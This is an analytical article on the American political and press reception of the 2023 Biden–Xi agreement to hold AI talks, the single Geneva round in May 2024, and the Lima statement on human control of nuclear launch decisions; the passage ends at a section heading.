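# American reception of the Biden–Xi AI talks and the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

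## What the two governments agreed, and whose response counts

In November 2023, US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Officials met once, in Geneva, in May 2024. Six months later, in Lima, the two leaders affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of this was legally binding.

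Small agreements like these can help a president at home by showing that talks with a rival produce something, but they can also make the president look soft. The day after the first agreement, Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) wrote in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* that Biden "cannot afford to appear conciliatory", given the hostility to China in both parties. Whether the AI steps actually gained or lost him support is a separate question, and answering it requires being clear about what the steps were.

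### Woodside, Geneva, Lima

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, California. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) mentions AI in one sentence of its thirteen paragraphs, reporting that the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The rest covers other topics, including fentanyl, contacts between the two militaries, Taiwan, Ukraine and climate.

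A readout is a government's published summary of a diplomatic meeting. The other side does not sign it and can publish a different one, as Beijing did here. In the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), the presidents agreed to promote dialogue in various areas "including China-U.S. government talks on AI", and the sentence does not mention risk or safety. Huang and colleagues noticed the vaguer Chinese wording and called the result on AI a "modest deliverable".

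The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese delegates came from five government bodies, including the foreign ministry and the internet regulator, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the two sides "exchanged perspectives", and the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. PBS News' *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that Chinese officials, in a separate summary, objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI. Watson announced no joint result and no date for a second round, and no second round took place under Biden.

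Biden and Xi took the last step on 16 November 2024, when they met alongside an Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Peru. The White House said both leaders affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Chinese officials made the same point in their own summary, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

The agreement lacked much of what arms control usually involves. There was no treaty, which would have needed the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The two governments never signed a common text, and Congress never voted on one. They also set up no way to check on each other, and it is hard to see how they could have done so quickly. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe the structure of nuclear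 command systems as opaque and very different from country to country. An outsider has little chance of telling whether software in a bunker supports an officer's decisions or replaces the officer.

A binding promise would also have raised a constitutional problem. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* noted in 2023 that American law arguably prevents a president from accepting a ban of this sort without Congress. Biden's steps avoided the problem because they were not binding.

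### What a machine could do in nuclear command

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, carry the leader's decision and transmit launch orders. Specialists usually add "communications" and use the abbreviation NC3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) compares it to a nervous system connecting the land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate US systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a projected cost of $154 billion over ten years.

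Radars and infrared satellites watch for missile launches. Another system combines their data and checks whether the two kinds of sensor agree, since the same fault is unlikely to affect both at once. Officers pass the assessment to the president, who can confer with advisers, from a specially equipped aircraft if necessary. The president alone then decides whether to order a launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on launch authority explains that the president needs no agreement from military advisers or Congress. Hardened satellites and relay aircraft help carry any launch order to the crews.

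AI could enter at almost any point in this chain. Su and colleagues sort the existing and possible uses into warning, targeting and decision support. Software that sifts sensor data faster than people can might give a president a few more minutes to think. It might also report an attack that is not happening, and engineers have little data to train it on because there have been so few nuclear crises. At an expert workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025), one presenter called logistics and predictive maintenance low-risk uses. Participants worried more about outputs that were meant to support rapid decisions and that no one would have time to check. They knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to add more AI to the system.

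Diplomats use "human control" to mean that a person, not a machine, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Americans usually say a "human in the loop". Others prefer a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can step in. Su and colleagues find that governments broadly agree on the principle but agree very little on its content, since they have yet to define which actions a human must oversee.

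The Lima sentence requires only that a human make the decision to launch, so it would still be satisfied if a president launched because an AI system had falsely reported an attack. Warning systems have made that mistake before. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system reported an American missile attack that did not exist, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. General Anthony Cotton, as head of the command responsible for American nuclear forces, said that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop, and nothing agreed in Lima prevented that.

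### American policy before Woodside

By the time Biden met Xi in California, the United States had already promised more than the Lima statement would ask of it.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first promise of 2022 in July, in a paper for the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), commits the three governments to keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They presented this as consistent with "long-standing policy" rather than as something new.

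The Pentagon repeated the commitment that October, in nearly the same words, in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the administration's formal statement of nuclear policy. The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph on accidental and unauthorized launch, after an assurance that American land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, and it reads as a description of existing practice. On the same page, the Pentagon complained that it had made "little progress" with China on strategic dialogue and crisis management despite consistent efforts.

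The 2022 formula includes a promise to keep humans involved in actions critical to *informing* a decision. On a natural reading, those actions include at least some of the warning and analysis that comes before the decision. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself.

Washington then tried to interest other countries. On 16 February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, American officials announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding guidelines for states to endorse. The first version included the nuclear commitment, reworded as something all states "should" do, and the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated it as a central point of the proposal. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's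 under secretary for arms control, was still promoting it on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly.

The final version, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) dates to 9 November 2023, omitted the sentence. A few days later, Steene and Jenks (2023) published the full text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped to develop the declaration. Its ten measures include legal reviews and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None mentions nuclear weapons, and the closest is a call for senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications".

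Two days before the Woodside summit, Jenkins explained why Washington had removed the nuclear sentence from the declaration. In remarks that Breaking Defense quoted, Jenkins said many governments had welcomed the sentence, but consultations had shown that the subject needed much more discussion, and Washington did not want the sentence to become a "stumbling block" to endorsement. Jenkins did not name the states that objected. By then 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

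The deletion changed what the United States asked of other countries but not its own commitment. In May 2024 Paul Dean, of the State Department's arms control bureau, told reporters that Washington "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI" and would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, as the news site Nordot reported.

The United States gave up nothing new in Lima, because the commitment required no change to American policy. Any president could have dropped that policy quietly before, whereas dropping it after a president had affirmed it alongside a rival might do some slight diplomatic harm. If either side moved, it was probably China, which had stayed out of the Political Declaration and was one of the two countries Dean had invited to speak up.

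This removed the most obvious ground for domestic criticism, since opponents could hardly say that Biden had traded away a military advantage. They could still argue against engagement, the policy of regular official talks with Beijing, from which critics say the United States loses more than it gains. These critics object to holding the meeting at all, whatever the two sides say at it.

### Who could respond, and how to tell

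Congress is the most powerful of the three audiences that matter here, but it had the least need to act. Members can pass laws, withhold money, summon officials to hearings and demand reports. They fund and oversee nuclear command and control every year, mostly through the defense authorization act, which sets military policy, and some wrote their own bills to address worries about machines and nuclear launch. But a readout does not require congressional approval, so senators had no vote on the Woodside agreement, and any who disliked it had to go out of their way to oppose it. A reaction was most likely to come from the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, created in January 2023, whose members have strong reason to comment on a summit with Xi.

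Reporters and editors cannot change an agreement, but they largely determine whether voters hear of it. That power matters here because the AI talks took up one sentence in thirteen paragraphs. An editor can lead with the talks, put them in the eleventh paragraph or leave them out.

The national-security community is a looser group of serving and retired officers, former officials, and scholars at research institutes. They influence policy indirectly, as sources for journalists, witnesses before congressional committees, and recruits for new administrations. Politicians can defend a step more easily if this community treats it as serious, and the next president has more reason to let it lapse if the community dismisses it as empty or naive.

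Support for these steps has to be judged by what one can observe. A step gains support when people who had a choice back it: a member of Congress praises it or cites it in a bill, a newspaper endorses it in an editorial, a former official from the other party defends it, or a later administration keeps it. It loses support when members of Congress condemn it, try to forbid or defund the talks, or use it against the president in a campaign, and when commentators who had been open to it turn against it. A shift in the polls would also count if the pollster asked about the step itself and not about China or AI in general.

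A recorded vote is better evidence than a press release, because an opponent can use the vote in an advertisement, while a press release carries almost no political risk for its author. A president's decision to keep a policy from a predecessor of the other party is better evidence still, since he has a strong incentive to criticize what he inherited.

A Republican could vote enthusiastically for the principle that humans should control nuclear weapons and still regard affirming it with Xi Jinping as a waste of a summit. A law on human control therefore counts as support for the Lima statement only if its sponsors connected the two.

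Silence is the hardest response to interpret. A member of Congress who says nothing about the Geneva talks may approve of them, think them harmless, be saving criticism for something bigger, or never have heard of them. Approval is especially likely to go unrecorded, because few politicians issue statements approving of a minor meeting. Silence about the Lima meeting is even harder to interpret, because Biden and Xi met there eleven days after Donald Trump had won the presidential election, when most people in Washington were paying attention to other things.

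Comparison helps a little in interpreting a politician's silence on AI. Each summit dealt with many subjects, so a politician who attacked Biden that week over Taiwan or fentanyl but didn't mention AI knew about the summit, and was probably either indifferent to the AI agreement or thought AI made a poor target. If the same politician said nothing about any of the subjects, the silence on AI means very little. Trump's agreements with Xi in 2026 allow a second comparison, between what the same people said about similar steps under a Democrat and under a Republican.

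## Woodside, November 2023: the agreement to hold talks

### What critics wanted beforehand

On 8 November, a week before Biden met Xi, thirteen Republicans on the Select Committee wrote to Biden listing ten steps he should get Beijing to announce before the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco ended (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2023). Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, the chairman, signed first, and none of the committee's Democrats signed.

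None of the ten concerned AI. Five concerned people whom China was holding or would not let leave, including American detainees, the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and relatives of several Uyghur Americans. In three others, the signers wanted the Chinese military to stop making unsafe approaches to American ships and aircraft, operating on Taiwan's side of the Taiwan Strait, and harassing Philippine resupply missions to a disputed reef. The last two were identity checks on buyers of fentanyl ingredients and the suspension of a labor program in Xinjiang.

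The signers complained more broadly that Biden had delayed or dropped measures against China to get its officials to agree to talks. They called the result "zombie engagement". By their count, the administration had sanctioned ten Chinese entities for illegal fishing since January 2021, but only six officials for human rights violations in Tibet and Xinjiang. However, they strongly supported the tighter export controls on chips and the new limits on American investment in China. Advanced AI depends on those chips, so some of Biden's harshest critics in the House agreed with him on the part of the rivalry closest to AI.

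Twenty-two Republican senators, nearly half of the party's total, issued their own statement on 14 November, which did not mention AI either. Jim Risch of Idaho, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, led the group, and his office published the text as *Risch, Colleagues* (2023). The senators mainly feared that Biden wanted a "reset" that would rescue Xi from the economic problems he had caused in China. They also found it "astounding" that Biden would meet Xi without a Chinese commitment on fentanyl or the release of three detained Americans, Mark Swidan, David Lin and Kai Li, and they warned him not to "give an inch" on Taiwan.

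The House members' silence on AI means little, because the White House had not yet emphasized the subject. When officials briefed reporters the evening after the letter, a Reuters correspondent had to ask whether AI would come up, and an official said it was "possible", along with fentanyl and the detainees (White House, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials*, 2023). The senators' silence is a little more informative, because three days before their statement a Hong Kong newspaper had reported that Biden was about to join Xi in banning some military uses of AI. That would have been an obvious target for senators looking for concessions to attack. But they may have missed the story, disbelieved it, or finished their text before they saw it.

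### The report of a ban

On Saturday 11 November, the South China Morning Post published *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang. The article described a "landmark agreement" that the two presidents would announce the following Wednesday. Citing two unnamed sources, it said the ban would cover AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

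In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested a rule requiring a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, according to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Bonnie Glaser, who ran the Indo-Pacific program at the German Marshall Fund, told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control. She thought China had shown interest in discussing rules for AI and that Washington should welcome that interest.

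Specialists objected to the word "ban" because neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal agreement. He said China's AI diplomacy still focused on countering American efforts to set standards, especially military ones, and that Beijing often refuses to endorse "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically loaded. Matt Murray, the senior American official for the Asia-Pacific summit, told reporters that he did not expect an agreement on AI.

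The newspaper's sources had also combined an easy proposal, on nuclear weapons, with a very hard one, on conventional weapons. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, considered human control of nuclear weapons the easiest thing for the two countries to agree on. "Even the craziest dictator can probably agree," he told Breaking Defense. Conventional weapons, he said, were "murkier". But other countries had resisted even the nuclear principle enough that Washington dropped it from its Political Declaration.

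A ban on autonomous weapons would have faced much bigger problems, starting with the definition. Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it operates without any human oversight and no one can switch it off. Under that definition, China could support a ban and still build nearly any system its armed forces might want. China also showed little enthusiasm for wider talks on the subject. It abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution that did little more than ask governments for their views on such weapons, while 164 countries, including the United States, voted in favor.

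After the summit that Wednesday, Biden listed three results, the third being that experts from both countries would meet to "discuss risk and safety issues" in AI. He did not announce a ban. Reporters then asked about Taiwan, trust in Xi, election interference, Chinese military aircraft and, at length, Gaza, but not about AI, according to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023). Biden also seems to have spent little time on AI with Xi. Breaking Defense's *Still ways to go before mil-to-mil talks with China restart* (2023) quotes Sarah Beran, the National Security Council's senior official for China, as saying he "just very briefly touched on AI".

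It is unclear whether the two sources described a real negotiation that fell short or only passed on a hope. Either way, journalists and critics could compare the modest agreement Biden announced with the much larger one in the sources' story.

### A failure, a gain or a footnote

Reporters covering the whole summit generally put AI third, as Biden had. Bloomberg News' *Biden and Xi strike deals on military communications, fentanyl, AI* (2023), in the version run by the Pittsburgh news site TribLive, was among the accounts that gave AI more prominence, because the headline listed it as one of the deals. The story has one sentence on the AI agreement, which officials described as a way to stop AI from destabilizing global security. The same officials called the fentanyl agreement the most important one.

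*Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation* (Chalfant, 2023), published by the news site Semafor, mentioned the AI discussions in its first sentence, after fentanyl and the military channels. Chalfant judged that the meeting "met the modest expectations that the White House set for it". BenarNews, an American-funded outlet covering Asia, mentioned only the military channels in its headline, *Xi and Biden reinstate direct military talks* (2023).

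Selina Wang's analysis for ABC News, *Biden-Xi summit: Modest outcomes, from fentanyl to pandas* (2023), did not mention the AI talks, though it did report Xi's hint that China might send new pandas to California. NPR also gave the talks little attention. In an interview, National Security Council spokesman John Kirby praised the summit's "very tangible deliverables" and gave AI one short sentence. The host said there was no time to cover everything and asked about military contacts, fentanyl and the Middle East (Connecticut Public, *NSC spokesperson John Kirby says Biden-Xi meeting 'very productive'*, 2023).

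Journalists who wrote specifically about AI were more critical. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2023), a right-leaning wire service, reported that Biden "failed to achieve an important agreement on military use of the technology". Politics may not fully explain this criticism, since the wire service relied partly on the New York Times, which it said had also found no substantial progress on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons.

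New Scientist took a similar view in *Artificial intelligence* (2023). Its reporter mentioned the press reports from before the summit and noted that the presidents had reached no formal agreement on nuclear control, but thought the talks could still lead to one. The conservative Washington Times (2023) devoted a story to the AI talks. It opened with unnamed critics who warned that Biden could not trust China's government, and it also mentioned the rumored ban and reported that there was "no AI deal".

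These verdicts depended more on what a writer had expected than on the writer's politics. Chalfant and Selina Wang judged that the summit met the White House's own forecasts, which officials had deliberately kept low. Writers who had expected a military agreement on AI noted its absence. *The Joe Biden-Xi Jinping Summit*, in the foreign-policy magazine The National Interest, combined the two views. Its headline included the question "Nothing Accomplished?", yet the article called the list of agreements, which included the AI dialogue, "impressive". The author questioned whether any of them would last, since the disputes behind the tension remained.

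By contrast, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave the talks their own headline, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), though the story was only two sentences long. An American who followed the general news that week could easily have missed the talks.

### What the specialists said

Specialists on China were mostly mildly pleased. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, asked nine of its experts to assess the summit for Cottle, Roberts and colleagues' *Experts react*. In its introduction, the Council said the specific results were mostly limited to fentanyl and the military hotline. But Colleen Cottle, a former CIA analyst, called the AI talks "less anticipated but notable", and Hung Tran included them among the "useful results" that could keep tensions under control. The other seven wrote about subjects such as trade, climate and human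 rights. Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute told New Scientist that agreement on human control of nuclear weapons was "pretty low-hanging fruit", a view similar to Joe Wang's.

The most detailed advice came from Matt Sheehan, who wrote the AI part of the assessment by Huang and colleagues. He wanted American officials to learn which Chinese agency they were dealing with. The Cyberspace Administration wrote China's domestic AI rules, but the science ministry had led China's delegation to Britain's AI safety summit earlier that month, and the two had different interests and abilities.

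Sheehan also advised Washington not to aim mainly for a binding agreement, because each country would control its AI companies through its own regulations. The talks would be most useful, he argued, if officials learned how the other side's rules worked and compared methods for deploying AI safely. The two delegations might achieve this, but it would be hard to defend publicly because an exchange of best practices gives a president almost nothing to announce.

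The only named skeptic of China's intentions in the Washington Times story was Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a researcher at the RAND Corporation. According to the paper, he said that the Chinese government was lying and that the United States should call its bluff. But the quotation it took from his post on RAND's blog is about a different issue. He wanted Biden to warn Xi, "publicly and privately", against using AI to interfere in the 2024 elections. Biden could hardly do that without talking to Xi, and nothing in the quotation suggests that Beauchamp-Mustafaga opposed the talks.

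### Objections to AI talks and objections to meeting Xi

Republican politicians were much more hostile, but their criticism was rarely about AI. Michael McCaul of Texas, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the summit "yet another fruitless meeting" and said that such meetings made the United States "look incredibly weak". The committee's press release, *McCaul on President Biden's Disappointing Meeting with Chairman Xi* (2023), introduces his statement with the complaint that four hours of talks had yielded nothing substantial except a promise of more meetings.

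That was an accurate description of the AI agreement. The two presidents had agreed that officials would meet, but had not said who, when or about what exactly. Beran conceded much the same about the whole summit, telling reporters that the two sides had so far basically agreed to start talking. She considered that worthwhile because direct contact between leaders helped keep the competition under control. McCaul thought that meetings without results set a "horrible precedent". They disagreed over whether a meeting has any value of its own, and neither argument depended on AI.

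Gallagher's objection went further, because he wanted China to change its behavior before negotiations continued. His statement on the day of the summit, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published as *Chairman Gallagher on San Francisco Welcoming Xi Jinping with Open Arms* (2023), largely repeats the demands in the letter. He said the United States could not negotiate "at gunpoint" or with "hostage takers", so China must first stop its dangerous intercepts and free the detained Americans.

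On Fox News the same day, Gallagher attacked Biden's argument that economic trouble would make Xi less aggressive abroad. He thought Xi might just as well become more aggressive to distract people from the economy. The Hill covered his remarks in *GOP rep calls Biden's 'argument' about Xi a 'stupid bet'* (2023). The following spring, he and Matt Pottinger, a former Trump official, developed his case against engagement with China. Taken literally, his conditions ruled out all talks, including those on AI, but he did not say so.

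Nikki Haley, who was running for the Republican presidential nomination, focused more on what Biden should tell Xi than on whether they should meet. Five days before the summit, she said on television that Biden had "begged for this meeting" and predicted that he would spend it talking about "the weather", meaning climate policy. She wanted him to confront Xi over fentanyl, the theft of intellectual property and a Chinese spy base in Cuba, according to the Haley Campaign's *Haley to Biden* (2023). After the summit, she told Fox News, "How embarrassing this all is," and turned to the Mexican border. She did not mention AI in her remarks in the Washington Examiner's *Nikki Haley calls Biden meeting with Xi Jinping 'embarrassing'*, although the newspaper listed it among the summit's subjects.

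All three left the AI talks alone, probably because fentanyl, Taiwan and the detainees were better subjects for criticism. Voters knew about fentanyl, which was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, and they could sympathize with detained Americans and their families. An agreement that experts would discuss safety later gave an opponent very little to criticize.

The few explicit objections to cooperating with China on AI came from the unnamed critics in the Washington Times, who warned that China would not honor any deal. That is a serious objection to an arms agreement that no one can verify, but it applies less to a meeting where officials exchange views, because neither side has made a promise it could break. The rumor of a ban may have obscured this difference for a few days, since a ban is the kind of agreement such critics fear.

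Democrats did little to promote the talks. Biden thanked a bipartisan delegation that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had led to China in October, but for its help on fentanyl, not on AI. On the day of the summit, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Ted Lieu of California were on Capitol Hill with the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, to show a short film in which faulty AI drives the United States and China into war. Markey argued that Congress needed to pass a law because nothing Xi told Biden would bind later presidents. He did not oppose the new talks, but he did not present them as an answer to the danger shown in the film or give Biden credit for them.

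### What the United States gave in return

McCaul's one specific charge was that Biden had "made concessions to get this meeting – only to make more concessions". His example was the removal of a Chinese organization from the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that American companies generally cannot supply without a license. If the United States had made a concession in exchange for the AI talks, one would expect it to be this removal.

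The organization was the Institute of Forensic Science, which belongs to China's Ministry of Public Security. The Trump administration had put it on the list in 2020 over alleged abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities. According to an NPR report carried by WYSO (2023), the institute's work includes population genetics, the study of how groups of people differ genetically. This work is sensitive because the institute is a police laboratory in a country that monitors and detains an ethnic minority.

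China had been asking for the change since at least October 2023, when Semafor's *US sanctions Chinese network for fueling fentanyl crisis* reported that Beijing wanted Washington to lift sanctions on two Chinese agencies in return for help against drugs, and that the administration was resisting. By 13 November the administration had given way, at least on the institute. Filter's *China to Target Fentanyl Precursors, Deepening the Synthetic Drug War* credits Bloomberg with breaking the news of the exchange that day. The presidents announced the fentanyl cooperation on 15 November, and the removal took effect the next day.

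The Bureau of Industry and Security's official notice, *Entity List Removal* (2023), gives no reason for the decision, but it says that removals require a unanimous vote of a committee that includes the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. The Pentagon could therefore have blocked this removal and did not, which suggests that the objection to it was mainly about human rights rather than military risk.

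The State Department was more open about the reason. Its spokesman, Matt Miller, said the listing had been "a barrier to achieving cooperation" on the chemicals used to make fentanyl (Ching, 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). He said the removal was appropriate given what China was willing to do about those chemicals, and that the administration had to make "tough decisions". Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, told Ching that the fentanyl trade was a grave concern but that both parties also cared about the genocide of the Uyghurs. Asat's brother was one of the prisoners whose release the Select Committee Republicans had demanded.

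On 1 December Republican Senators Marsha Blackburn, Katie Britt, Bill Hagerty and J.D. Vance asked the Commerce Department to put the institute back on the list. They agreed in their letter that stopping the chemicals was "paramount" but objected to rewarding China before it had acted (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2023). House Republicans made the same complaint at a hearing that month, which Inside U.S. Trade covered in *Republicans decry trade of entity list removal for China's help on fentanyl*. Nathaniel Moran of Texas said the United States would have "egg on our face" if it had given China what it wanted without getting results.

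Matthew Axelrod, the Commerce official in charge of enforcement, defended the exchange at that hearing. According to the South China Morning Post's *China 'not willing' to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed*, he said the listing had been an obstacle to cooperation against a drug that was killing more than 100,000 Americans a year. (Roughly that many were dying from overdoses of all drugs, and fentanyl caused most of those deaths.) He said some Chinese companies had already stopped operating, but it was too early to measure the results, and the administration would not simply trust China. In February 2024, the Congressional Research Service (2024) cited a White House report that China had shut down some suppliers.

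McCaul was right that Biden had made a concession, and the administration barely disputed it, but Biden made it in return for help on fentanyl. Beijing had made the concession a condition of that help by October, American officials confirmed this in public, and the senators and House members who attacked the exchange described it the same way. None of these accounts connects the institute with AI.

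The Select Committee Republicans made a broader version of the charge, that Biden had been holding back sanctions all along to secure engagement with China. Officials denied it on the press call before the summit. They pointed to new restrictions on investment, tighter chip controls and actions against Chinese entities over forced labor and human rights, and insisted that "our China policy has not changed". When a PBS reporter asked what they had offered Xi to come, one official talked about protocol and logistics and said that nothing about the preparations seemed especially new. These replies did not really answer the Republicans, who in their letter had already credited Biden with the chip and investment rules and were complaining that he had withheld sanctions on officials. But even if they were right, the restraint they described had begun long before anyone proposed talks on AI, and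 it would have been in exchange for a whole year of diplomacy.

Cottle thought Xi also gained from the event itself, as the warm welcome gave him photographs he could use to win back foreign investors. Dexter Tiff Roberts, another of the Atlantic Council's experts, thought Xi had given more than he got, because China's weak economy had forced him to be friendly while American tariffs and technology restrictions stayed in place.

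At the December hearing, Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, asked whether, if China could get an organization off the list by offering help with fentanyl, the United States would also remove Huawei, the Chinese technology company, in return for help on climate change. One could ask the same about AI, where Beijing's obvious demand would be an end to the chip controls. Xi complained at Woodside that the controls were an attempt at "technological containment". Biden replied that the United States would not supply technology that China could use against it militarily, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which cited CNN. His administration had tightened the controls a month earlier, and it left them in place after China agreed to the talks.

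## Geneva, May 2024: the only round of talks

Officials took six months to arrange the talks that Biden and Xi had agreed on. *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt) reports that Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to go ahead. On 14 May, roughly nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. The Japan Times (2024) reported that both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer.

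### The two delegations

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led an American delegation of officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting for China. His name comes from the Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on technology and international politics.

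Beijing chose Yang even though he came from outside his ministry's arms control department, which normally negotiated on global AI governance. The newsletter's author inferred from this that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States, with AI safety secondary, while Washington saw it as a professional discussion of AI risk.

Neither government listed anyone from its defense ministry, although the rumor before the Woodside summit had been about weapons. The American delegation did include people from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls.

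The two sides also wanted to talk about different things. The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), a Washington think tank, predicted this a month in advance in a note quoted in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024). According to the note, Washington mainly wanted to discuss how to manage the most advanced and risky AI models, while Beijing preferred to discuss developing AI together.

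Tong Zhao, the Carnegie scholar who had doubted the rumor of a ban, told Han that China still hoped to gain insight and influence by attending, and to look like a responsible power. Zhao did not expect much discussion of military uses. He said that Chinese policy experts supported keeping humans in the loop for nuclear weapons, but that China's leaders found the topic "politically unappealing".

### Promising very little

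American officials, speaking anonymously, told reporters before the meeting that they planned no joint statement or "deliverables" (results a government can announce). They ruled out joint research with China and said that American "technology protection policies", which include the limits on chip sales, were "not up for negotiation".

The fullest report of the briefing is Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’*. Its reporter thought the officials "seemed at pains to lower expectations", and their answers support that impression. Asked whether the two countries might agree to keep AI out of nuclear command, an official would not "pre-judge any specifics". Election interference was not specifically on the agenda. When asked about Chinese hackers stealing American AI, officials gave a vague reply about discussing each side's concerns.

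The officials then had to explain why the meeting was worth holding. One compared it to Cold War talks with the Soviet Union on avoiding nuclear war, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). Another, whom Han quoted, said that much of the world would find American ideas about safe AI more credible if Washington was seen "engaging seriously" with China. Even a hawk could accept this second argument, because it treats the talks as a way to win over third countries and works even if China never agrees to anything.

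The caution made political sense. Michael McCaul had accused Biden in November of making concessions to get a meeting, and after this briefing it would have been hard to accuse Biden of planning to trade away the chip controls. But the caution also led reporters to write their previews largely about what would not happen. Capelouto (2024) ran under the headline *US and China’s AI talks likely won’t result in any deals*. The Washington Times (2024) reminded its readers of the rumored weapons ban and added that no such agreement had yet emerged. In the Washington Post, Dou (2024) helped the administration's case more by opening with the purpose of the talks, which was to prevent "disastrous accidents and unintended war".

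### One meeting, two accounts

The day after the meeting, the governments published separate accounts that were similar in tone. Adrienne Watson of the National Security Council called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese foreign ministry called it in-depth, professional and constructive. Both said that AI brought benefits as well as risks. Watson wrote that open lines of communication were an important part of "responsibly managing competition", and the Chinese side recommitted to what the two presidents had agreed in California.

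Each account also contained a complaint. Watson's was about the misuse of AI, though she did not say what kind. Geopolitechs guessed that she meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and thought the administration needed to mention such things for its domestic audience with an election approaching. Domestic politics is a plausible explanation, but it cannot be the whole one, because officials had told reporters before the talks that China's civilian and military uses of AI often undermined American security, and that they would tell the Chinese delegation so.

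The Chinese ministry objected to American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules for AI. Watson did not mention the United Nations and wrote only of building "global consensus".

These two complaints dominated American coverage. On the day of the talks, before either government had described them, the Associated Press used the plain headline *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024). A day later, the agency's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) opened with the American accusation and the Chinese rebuke, and its full headline contained both.

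This coverage did not show that each complaint took up only one sentence in a mostly friendly account. But the reporters had little else to work with, because the rest of both texts consisted of general statements about safety and cooperation that either government could have written before the meeting. By contrast, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, put the Chinese foreign ministry's praise in the headline and its criticism of American "hegemony" in the line below.

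The complaints were part of the same dispute. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) points out that Washington justified its export controls partly by the danger that China would misuse AI. Each delegation was therefore objecting to the other's reasons as well as its actions.

If Watson included the line about misuse to protect Biden at home, it probably worked. A headline about his officials accusing China of misusing AI was of very little use to anyone who wanted to call him soft on China.

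### A useful channel or a mismatch

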